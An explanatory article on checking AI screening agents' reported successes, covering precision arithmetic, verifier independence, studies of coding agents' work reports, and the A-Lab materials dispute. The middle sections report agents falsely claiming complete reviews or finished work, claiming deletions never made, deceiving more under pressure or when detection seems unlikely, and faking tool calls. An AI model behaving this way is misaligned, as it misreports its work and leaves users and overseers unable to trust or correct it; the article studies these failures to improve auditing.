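# Human curation of AI-agent screening results: auditing reported successes against independent checks

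## What a screening agent reports and what there is to check

A screening agent is an AI system that works through a large set of candidates on its own and marks each one as passed or rejected. The candidates may be open mathematical problems, predicted materials, programs that might contain security flaws, or research papers that might belong in a review. The set is usually far too large for the people running the agent to read, so they receive a list of successes instead. Human curation is the work of sorting the real successes on that list from the false ones.

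Screening pipelines differ a good deal in detail, but most of them run through the same stages:

1. Someone fixes the candidate set and a criterion for success.
2. The agent attempts each candidate. It writes a proof, edits code, runs a simulation or reads a paper, and it leaves behind an artifact (the file, proof, sample or measurement itself) along with its own account of what it did.
3. An automated verifier, which is a program or another AI model, judges the artifact. Failures often go back to the agent for another try.
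4. Whatever survives becomes a reported pass.
5. People sort the reported passes. Some projects do this for every pass, some for a handful, and some not at all.
6. The team publishes a count, usually with a few of the best examples.

A screening agent can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a reported pass that fails an independent check. A missed success is a good candidate that the agent rejected. Precision is the share of reported passes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the agent passed. Both depend on the candidates in the set, and precision depends most on the base rate, which is the share of good candidates before screening.

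### Precision when successes are rare

Suppose an agent screens 10,000 candidate compounds, of which 100 have the wanted property. It passes 90% of those 100 and, by mistake, 5% of the other 9,900. Its list then contains 90 true successes and 495 false passes, so about 15% of the 585 compounds on it have the property.

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of good candidates that pass, which is the same thing as recall) and f for the false-pass rate (the share of bad candidates that pass). Then

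precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The false-pass rate is easy to confuse with the share of reported passes that are false. In the example, the false-pass rate is 5%, but 85% of the reported passes are false. A developer can therefore accurately advertise the 5% rate even though a user finds most of the list worthless.

Here is the same agent, with d at 90% and f at 5%, on four different sets of 10,000:

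| Base rate | Real passes | False passes | Precision | Passes to review per real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 1.06 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% | about 57 |

The agent is the same in every row. A team that measures 95% precision on a test set where half the candidates are good has learned very little about the agent's precision in a search where one in a thousand is good.

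The last column is the inverse of precision. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, derive it as 1 + (1 − b)f / (b·d) and propose reducing it because expert time is the scarce resource. They also explain why accuracy, the share of all candidates judged correctly, is a poor guide. The agent in the 1% row judges just under 95% of its candidates correctly, but a program that rejected every compound would score 99%.

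*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied the same argument to medical research. Its example is a study that tests 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has a 60% chance of detecting each real link and uses the usual 5% threshold for chance findings, a link that just crosses the threshold has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being real. The paper then adds bias, meaning that researchers present as findings some analyses that should have come out negative. If they do this with 10% of those analyses, the chance drops to 4.4 in 10,000.

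Ioannidis also worked out what happens when several teams test the same question and one of them gets a positive result. The same reasoning applies to agents, which can easily retry. Suppose the agent in the 1% row makes ten attempts at each compound and keeps the compound if any attempt passes. If the errors on each attempt are independent, the false-pass rate rises from 5% to about 40%, and precision falls to about 2.5%. Real errors probably repeat across attempts, so the actual changes would be smaller, but in the same direction.

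Lowering the false-pass rate improves precision more than raising the detection rate does. In the 1% row, precision starts at 15%. Raising detection from 90% to 100% increases it to 17%, while cutting false passes from 5% to 1% increases it to 48%.

Nobody can work out these rates from the agent's report alone. This agent passes 585 compounds when 100 are good, but an agent with the same detection rate and no false passes would also pass 585 if 650 were good. Someone has to check a sample of the passes to tell the two cases apart. Missed successes are harder to find. The ten good compounds that the agent missed are among 9,415 rejections, so a person checking rejections at random would find about one in every 940.

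### Four questions inside one "success"

The arithmetic assumes that each candidate is definitely either good or not. In a real pipeline, "success" can refer to four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The most basic check is whether the work ran at all. An agent can report a result from a simulation that crashed or a test it never ran, and a reviewer can usually tell from its logs and files.

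The next check is whether the result meets the stated criterion, such as whether the tests pass, the proof is valid, or the measured value clears the threshold. Automated verifiers work best for this check.

A result can meet the success criterion without being what anyone wanted, as happens in software repair. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that pairs bug reports from real projects with the developers' own tests, and it counts a patch (a proposed code change) as a success if those tests pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which builds stronger tests for the same tasks, assumes that a correct patch must pass the original tests but that an incorrect one may pass too. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had already passed, about one in five, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Before that count, the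 SWE-ABS team had inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required quirks of the official fix that a good alternative patch might lack.

Mathematics has the same gap even though its checkers are far stricter. In the programming language Lean, a small, fixed program can confirm every step of a proof, but it confirms the proof only for the statement as someone typed it in. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 such statements maintained by a Google DeepMind team and its collaborators, has had 291 repaired because they did not express the intended mathematics. When the maintainers look through the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find in the collection, they mostly discover more misstatements. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a search through open Erdős problems that produced 63 technically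 correct answers, of which 13 addressed the problem as intended.

The remaining claim to check is novelty, because a result can be correct and useful but decades old. The word "new" can also have different meanings. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that the materials from their robotic A-Lab were new to the lab's prediction platform, but not necessarily to science.

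A published count rarely makes clear which of these claims somebody checked. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, says that AI screening, expert review and machine proof checking "support different claims". Adding their successes into a single total hides that difference.

### How far each check stands from the agent

A check is independent to the extent that its result does not depend on the agent's own account, code or judgement. The usual options, from least to most independent, are the agent's own review, another copy of the same model, a different model, a deterministic test, a person, and a separate measurement.

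An agent that reviews its own work can see its earlier reasoning and may repeat the same mistake. The evidence is mixed on how much authorship itself biases the verdict. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models favoured their own answers over other models' answers, and on average did so more strongly when their own answers were wrong. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models and found little or no such bias when a model had to accept or refuse a correction to its own draft and a program could confirm that the correction was right. The bias seems to be worst where quality is a matter of opinion.

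A fresh copy of a model doesn't see the original's conversation, but it has the same training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how such similarity between models affects verification across nine benchmarks. Each verifier saw only a problem and a proposed answer. Its gain was the share of the answers it accepted that were correct, minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger within a model family and largest across families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. One explanation in the paper is that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving (Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs), so a second check by the same model finds few additional errors.

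So a different model is better, though the advantage may be modest for the strongest current models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much this weakens the evidence from a panel of AI judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much statistical information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ten open-weight models with r = 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate, but their r was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Unlike the 2025 paper, this one found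 that frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. A unanimous panel is therefore clearly weaker evidence than it looks, although the formula doesn't predict how often the majority is right (the three frontier models' majority vote was right 93% of the time).

A deterministic test gives the same verdict however persuasive the agent's write-up is. Its independence depends on who wrote it, so a test that the agent wrote or could edit ranks near the bottom of the order, with the agent's own review. Even an outside test checks only what it was written to check, so a person ranks higher. A mathematician, for example, can notice that a valid proof addresses a trivial misreading of the problem.

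A separate measurement, such as a second laboratory analysing the same sample with its own instrument, does not depend on the agent's reasoning, but it still misses whatever the instrument cannot detect.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks people lower. It orders eight kinds of check by soundness (whether passing the check means that the claim is true) and by how hard they are to game. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests, then physical measurements and simulators. Human experts come sixth, and a model's own judgement comes last. The disagreement is mostly about what to rank. A test is better than a person at establishing that a result meets a fixed criterion, because it doesn't get tired and can't be flattered, but it can't show whether the criterion was the right one. Ding and colleagues also stress that one system can combine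 several kinds of check. A proof may be certain while the translation of the problem into formal language rests on a model's opinion, and the certainty of the proof then makes the translation seem credible even though nobody has tested it.

### What people add and what they cost

The question is what human curation adds to all these automated checks, and whether that justifies the hours it takes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches at three effort settings each. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and the reviewers could run tests of their own. At every setting they accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The reviews were cheap, at around nine cents each for the most expensive model. The team then rechecked the labels that the stronger SWE-ABS tests had assigned. AI agents applied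 written rules, a human author checked each patch, and the team changed 11 of the 90 labels. In seven cases the test had faulted a patch over a detail that the bug report never asked for. The criterion for calling a patch wrong remained doubtful even after this, because an AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 patches still labelled wrong, the report may not require what the failing test checks.

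Work of that kind is slow. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark for which thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and the grading must be repeated for every new AI system. At one hour per item, the 585 passes in the worked example would take one person about fifteen weeks, most of it spent on false passes. Better automated filters shorten the list. Nie and colleagues had one model propose specific errors in a solution and another judge whether each error was real and serious. Compared with methods that poll a model repeatedly, this cut the number of invalid solutions left for people by 46% on average, while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones in tests. A cut of that size would reduce the 495 false passes to about 267, which would still be three quarters of the list. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*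 (2026) proposes automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review only where the stakes are high.

A person's signature also does not guarantee that a check took place. Ding and colleagues point out that if a project records only "accept" or "reject", a careful approval looks the same as one given without checking. They also describe a study of a coding agent whose human reviewers saw only the program's visible output. No task fully succeeded under that arrangement, because the faults were in code the reviewers could not see.

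## Coding agents' reports compared with their own records

Coding agents are convenient for testing self-reports because the software that runs them logs every file they open and every command they issue. Researchers can compare an agent's final message with that log or with the final state of the system it worked on. This comparison shows only whether the agent did what it claimed, which is easier to determine than whether the work was good.

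### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which tests agents on the tedious but feasible job of reading a large set of files and writing a short brief on them. Three of its five scenarios are code reviews (a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release). In the other two, the agent vets 240 files of mathematical proofs or writes a work plan based on a software team's backlog. Each set of files fits within the amount of text that the models can take in at once, so the agent has room to read every file. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set. Their prompts applied no pressure and included a request to report how the agent had scoped its review.

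The team ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario, for a total of 1,140 runs. The total excludes the three code reviews for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused them. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. An AI judge then compared each final report with the list of untouched files.

Even by that lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The runs divide as follows:

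| Coverage claim in the final report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| No mention of the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Gap disclosed | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Every file touched | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews would mislead a reader, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, but their readers would know to look again. These figures pool scenarios whose defects differ in difficulty, so part of the 1.8-fold difference may come from which reviews the agents cut short. Still, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, compared with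 1.8% of the time when they had not.

Some runs certified the defective proof even after reading the faulty step. In these runs, the team had given a model only the defective proof file, and the reports restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form. The reports also claimed that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

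Splitting the work among subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) reduced the skipping. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600 when the team required subagents. The number of incomplete reviews that were misleading also fell, from 276 to 183. But their share of all incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, so a reader who received an incomplete review was even less likely to find out that it was incomplete.

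The team shaped the scenarios to elicit this behaviour, mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce it. The 67.9% rate therefore applies to long, demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. Screening a long list of candidates is often that kind of work, though.

### "Done", on the wrong branch

Researchers have studied agents' reports from ordinary work using SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 places where an earlier study had marked an agent's account of its work as inaccurate. They kept the 395 claims where the user had challenged the agent and the agent had then admitted the problem or corrected it. The logs were not enough to establish the state of the work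 for 56 of these. Two of the researchers independently classified the other 339 by comparing each claim with the original request and the log.

Overstated success was the largest class, with 235 claims (69.3%). Forty-five claims misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result, 42 gave a faulty technical explanation, and 28 attributed evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims belong to more than one class.

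One reason for the imbalance is probably that claims of success are easy to get wrong. "All changes are in place" covers every part of the request, so a single omission makes it false. In 110 of the 235 claims, some required part was missing or incorrect. In 71, the work failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated a real but intermediate result as proof that everything worked. For example, one agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

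The selection method probably matters too, because users complain about a broken feature but may not notice a wrong explanation of why it broke. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on challenges and admissions may distort the proportions.

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) that came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in the fork. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent investigated and pushed again under the expected branch name, but nothing changed. It then discovered that it was using the wrong repository, pushed to the fork and confirmed that the pull request could merge cleanly.

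The tests in that report really had passed and the push had happened, so a reviewer could have verified both and still accepted undelivered work. Someone had to open the pull request to catch the error.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how common such claims are when nobody has complained. They sampled sessions at random, took one report from each, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a similar rate in the same collection using an AI judge with a detailed rubric. The judge flagged overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions, though it rated only 1.8% as severe. It flagged 5.7% of Transluce's own coding sessions, so the rate evidently depends a lot on who is using the agent and for what. Most of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current.

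### Why one discount does not fit all agents

If agents overstated their success at a constant rate, readers could adjust every report by that amount. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that operate a desktop computer. Both attempted the same 361 tasks with a 100-step limit, and the benchmark's own programs scored the results.

| | Stronger agent (built on qwen3.7-plus) | Weaker agent (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) |
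|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| Share of claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Failures declared | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent never used its tool for declaring failure in roughly 9,100 calls, although an earlier stage of the same system refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before starting. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, but a comparison of only two agents, which differ in design as well as ability, is weak evidence for that. The weaker agent's 142 admissions may also be less candid than they look. Its 214 completion claims and the 147 runs that reached the step limit add up to all 361 tasks, so most of the admissions probably came from runs that had already used up their steps.

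A single discount would not work for every agent's success claims because, as with precision in screening, their reliability depends on the agent's success rate as well as its reporting habits. The stronger agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures (90%), and the weaker one in 118 of its 248 (48%). The weaker agent's claims were still less reliable, because it failed much more often. If the stronger agent moved to harder tasks, solved only 31% of them and kept the same habits, its claims would be right about 32% of the time instead of 81%.

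The stronger agent's claims were also less reliable in longer runs, with 88% correct when it finished within ten steps and 41% correct when it took more than fifty.

Other agents vary at least as much. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks from eight models. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was almost half in airline and retail tasks, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state. That check may have prevented false claims, though Advani cautions that one such domain cannot establish the cause.

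Any estimate of how far to discount an agent's reported successes must therefore come from a checked sample of that agent's reports on tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

### Success signals that referred to the wrong object

A success signal from ordinary software can be as misleading as the "Done" message. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) had sixteen copies of one agent search a database of 12,499 porous materials for the best one for storing methane. Before the main experiment, two trial agents ran for 65.5 hours to test the apparatus and exposed more than a dozen faults in which a success signal referred to the wrong object.

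The simulation program could return a success exit code even after a fatal error in its input, so the code showed only that the program had ended. The script that prepared each agent's workspace would have supplied the wrong database while reporting successful verification. Files meant to show that an agent was active could also make a blocked or dead agent appear active.

Kim made it a rule to judge success from the artifact produced. For a simulation, this meant looking for the expected output files and ignoring the exit code. For telling whether an agent was still running, it meant checking whether its transcript was growing. In the pull-request case, the rule would have required looking at the pull request.

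Most of these faults were in the test apparatus, not in anything an agent wrote, so they are weak evidence about agents' honesty. They do show how an honest agent can file a false report by relying on an exit code that means less than it appears to.

The main experiment then showed a limit of the rule. Fifteen of the sixteen agents chose the same material as the best, and the simulated value was reproducible. But the material's database entry was missing its negatively charged ions, and the simulation counted the space where they should have been as room for methane. The output files were genuine, and checking them could not reveal the error in the input.

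### Lies, errors or habits of summary

One reason to call these reports lies is that the agent often has access to the truth. In one of the failed runs that Kumar and colleagues quote, the agent wrote in its reasoning "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then marked the task as done. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a mailbox clean-up in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

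Agents also misreport more when they have a reason to. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that adds pressure, a reward, a chance to avoid detection, or a conflict between goals. The facts and tools are otherwise identical. Deception rates were higher with these additions for all nine models in every type of task. In tasks about reporting tool results, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8%. Lack of ability does not easily explain such a large difference. However, some of the additions conflict directly with accuracy, such as a requirement to preserve an earlier conclusion, so part of the increase may be misplaced obedience. Misreporting also does not require pressure, since it occurred in OverclaimBench, whose prompts contained none.

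There is also evidence that some false reports are honest errors. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of strategic deception. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success, and found that it reasoned that the requested action should have worked, without checking the state of the system, and then told the customer that it had worked.

In a test where an agent argues for a person to receive one work assignment over another, *Trilemma* (2026) found that agents sometimes had accurate information and talked themselves out of it, which is something between a lie and an error. Of the 20 false claims that agents acknowledged in their reasoning, they went on to argue away the doubt in 18 and ended up treating 12 as true.

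Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the problem as a mismatch between the report and the log, leaving intent aside. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three small open models to predict false reports of completion. When the classifier predicted one, a prompt told the agent to review its own history, which cut false reports by 40.6% on average. A drop that large probably means that some false reports occur because agents don't review their history, but the prompt may also work because it suggests that someone is checking.

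The third reading is that training has taught agents to end reports with a claim of success by default. Smyth and colleagues point out that on easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it as done go together, so rewarding one also rewards the other. On long tasks, the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have done it is still easy. A grader who sees only the final message may even prefer a report that falsely claims the work is complete to one that admits a gap. The same pressure could produce agents that exploit a test's scoring.

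They did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI's diagnosis that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

Habit seems the best explanation for most of the cases, because it explains why agents overclaim without any pressure and why so many of the false claims had real work behind them. It doesn't explain every case. Transluce's rubric separates agents that misread a real signal from agents that had no basis for their claims. In one example with no basis, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received sixteen empty replies. It then recorded specific decisions that the user had supposedly made and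 saved them as instructions for other agents.

Whether an agent is careless or deceptive mainly affects which records an auditor can trust. A deceptive agent may not leave an accurate log, as a careless one still does. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of a hacking incident that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Where deception is a serious possibility, the log has to come from software that the agent cannot alter.

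### Where self-reports remain useful

Reports in which an agent admits failure or incomplete work are worth checking first. In OverclaimBench, the agents that disclosed a gap in their reviews had missed about three quarters of the planted defects.

Reports can also help reviewers decide what to check first. Advani trained a simple classifier on the wording of agents' closing messages. Reviewers who examined the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best AI judge. About half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The AI judges did badly because they took confident closing language as evidence of success. The classifier's accuracy dropped when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks, and it would need labelled examples from each new setting.

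Reviewers can also use the log to rank runs by risk. Kumar and colleagues scored each run on signs such as its length, repeated actions and expressions of doubt in the agent's reasoning. The riskiest fifth of runs contained 52% of the failures. The number of words the agent produced was nearly as informative as the full score, so word count is a simple first filter.

A reviewer can also check a report claim by claim. Yang and colleagues turn their classes into questions for the reviewer. If the agent says the task is complete, which required outcomes and conditions has it established? If it cites a test, did the test run on the version it delivered? If it gives a number, does the number match the original record? Specific questions seem to help AI checkers as well. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues simply asked it to find them. A detector that used the same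 model with guidance based on their classes caught 87%, and a larger share of the claims it flagged were actually unfaithful.

All of these methods miss some false reports. With Advani's classifier, 28% of the false successes were outside the top tenth, so a team that reviewed only that tenth would miss them. Reviewers also need to check some reports they have no reason to doubt.

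## The A-Lab's reported new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It makes inorganic powders, analyses them and decides what to try next. In November 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists elsewhere went through the measurements by hand and concluded that it had made no new materials. The developers later rechecked the results themselves and concluded that 36 of 40 reported successes were correct.

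### How the laboratory chose and made its targets

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds. They kept compounds that were calculated to be stable or very nearly so and that the database marked as theoretical, meaning they had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main catalogue of measured crystals. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the team picked 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

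A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients for each target, based on similar compounds, and another model chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground the product and loaded it into an X-ray instrument. If none of these recipes gave a product that was more than half target compound, another program used the failures to suggest new ones. The laboratory tried 355 recipes in all.

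### How software read the X-ray patterns

A diffractometer shines X-rays at a powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The atoms in a crystal repeat at regular distances, so the scattered rays reinforce one another only at certain angles, producing a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where within that unit. A mixture produces the peaks of all its ingredients.

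Chemists usually interpret such a pattern by Rietveld refinement. The analyst proposes a list of crystal structures, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. The software then adjusts details such as the size of each repeating unit and the proportions of the mixture until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Refinement cannot identify a structure that is missing from the list, so a good match shows only that the listed structures could have produced the pattern.

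At the A-Lab, a neural network first identified the compounds in the pattern. The team had trained it on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds with the same elements. A second program then did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that it learned by trial and error, with a reward for reducing the mismatch in few steps. The team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The laboratory stopped working on a target once the refinement put it above 50% of the sample by weight.

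When the automated refinement fitted badly, the team analysed the pattern by hand and in some cases replaced the predicted structure with a modified version.

The 2023 paper reported 41 successes among the 58 targets, or 71%. Researchers obtained two more by regrinding and reheating one sample and making another at a higher temperature. The team believed nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

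### Known compounds in an ordered disguise

The main criticism concerns compositional disorder, in which atoms of different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. For example, if potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt, the two metals usually occupy the sodium positions at random. If each metal took fixed positions instead, the crystal would be an ordered compound, with a larger or less symmetrical repeating unit and often extra peaks in its X-ray diffraction pattern. Those peaks can be too faint to see when the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, because such elements scatter X-rays almost equally.

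The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, since the standard calculations need a whole atom at each position. A compound that chemists have known for decades in disordered form can therefore appear in the database as an ordered structure that nobody has made.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that this explains about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes. The critics, based at Princeton and University College London, went through all 43 products and tabulated the errors in 36. They left out the other seven, which the A-Lab had classed as partial successes because the target made up less than half of the sample.

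| Error | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Some syntheses have several errors, and 35 of the 36 have at least one.

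One example is a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg3NiO4, which the database predicts to be ordered. The ordering should produce extra diffraction peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none of them. The size of the repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so a random three-to-one mixture should be about 4.203, which is the value in the A-Lab's structure file. The sample was evidently a random mixture of a kind that chemists have studied for many years.

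In another case, the A-Lab's scans could not have shown whether a magnesium copper vanadium oxide was ordered or disordered. The two forms differ mainly in a peak at 9.3 degrees, and the scans started at 10 degrees.

Leeman and colleagues accept that three of the 58 targets were probably made as predicted, although the fits for two are poor. Other researchers had already reported all three, so Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials. This standard is strict for at least one of the three, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe2P2O9, because the report of it as a newly found mineral came out after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper.

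### Testing against known materials

Leeman and colleagues also object to the logic of the test, arguing that looking for signs of the target is not enough when so many compounds are already known. An experimenter must also try to explain the data by known materials, including leftover ingredients, contaminants and anything else the ingredients could plausibly form. It is reasonable to conclude that the new material is present only if it explains the data better than these do. If a simple, symmetrical structure fits about as well as a complicated one, the experimenter should choose the simple one, because extra adjustable values improve almost any fit.

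The A-Lab's fit for Ba2ZrSnO6, an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, left several diffraction peaks unexplained, but the critics accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were unreacted ingredients, and the others were BaSnO3, at 44% of the sample, and BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3, at 21%.

The A-Lab's neural network was trained to recognise known compounds, but its refinement program was trained to reduce a single measure of mismatch. Leeman and colleagues explain why no such number can establish what a sample is. The absence of one small peak can rule out the target while barely changing the total. A slightly wrong peak shape matters far less than a missing ingredient, but can add as much to the mismatch. A good analyst therefore looks for the particular peaks that would distinguish one explanation from another.

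The powders and diffraction patterns were all real, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the problem, though this kind of check catches many of the false reports by coding agents.

The critique also has weaknesses. It uses data taken from the plots in the A-Lab paper and acknowledges that these data are lower in quality than the original measurements. It does not refit all 43 patterns, and for many products it offers only a possible match. Where X-rays cannot distinguish the ordered form of a compound from the disordered one, the pattern doesn't show which form was made. In those cases, the critique concludes that the product is probably a known compound because it treats a known material as the default explanation. That rule is sensible for judging a claim of discovery, but the conclusion is inferred rather than measured.

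### The reply and the correction

Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, first raised his concerns on social media soon after the paper appeared. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, posted a reply in December 2023 in which he supplied more data and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve" (quoted in Chemistry World, 2024).

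That argument supports the experiment more than the reported count of new materials. Establishing what an autonomous system achieved still requires an outside check. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication. She also said that a knowledgeable person has to work out what was made until AI systems can handle shared sites.

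In a 2026 correction in *Nature*, the A-Lab team reports that it eventually reanalysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the results. The team confirmed the laboratory's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. It also removed a zinc chromium iron oxide, Zn2Cr3FeO8, which it had included in the training data by mistake, and narrowed "new" to mean new to the prediction platform. The 2023 paper by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, with "inorganic" replacing "novel".

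The various totals fit together as follows:

| Count | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | The 2023 claim, for targets made without human help |
| 43 of 58 | The 41, plus the two that people completed |
| 36 in the critics' table | The 43, minus the seven partial successes |
| 40 of 57 | The 41, minus Zn2Cr3FeO8, which also comes off the list of targets |
| 36 of 57 | The 40, minus the four inconclusive compounds |

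The critics' set of 36 compounds differs from the correction's set of 36. The critics' set includes Zn2Cr3FeO8 and the two compounds that people completed, none of which are in the correction's set. Both versions of the paper list 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, but the success rate falls from 71% in the original to 63% in the corrected version.

### Why "36 of 40" and "none" can both be right

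The correction measures how often the software was right when it reported that a target was present. For each of the 36 compounds, the team could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. The team also checked whether known compounds could explain the same peaks, the kind of test the critics had asked for.

The corrected paper defines success generously, counting a disordered version of a target as long as the composition and basic crystal structure are the same. It also says that confirming a target does not mean the sample was pure, and that many samples contain prominent by-products. The claim of "no new materials" is about something else, whether the laboratory made any compound that nobody had reported before. A laboratory that remade 36 known compounds without having seen their recipes would have 36 successes but no new materials.

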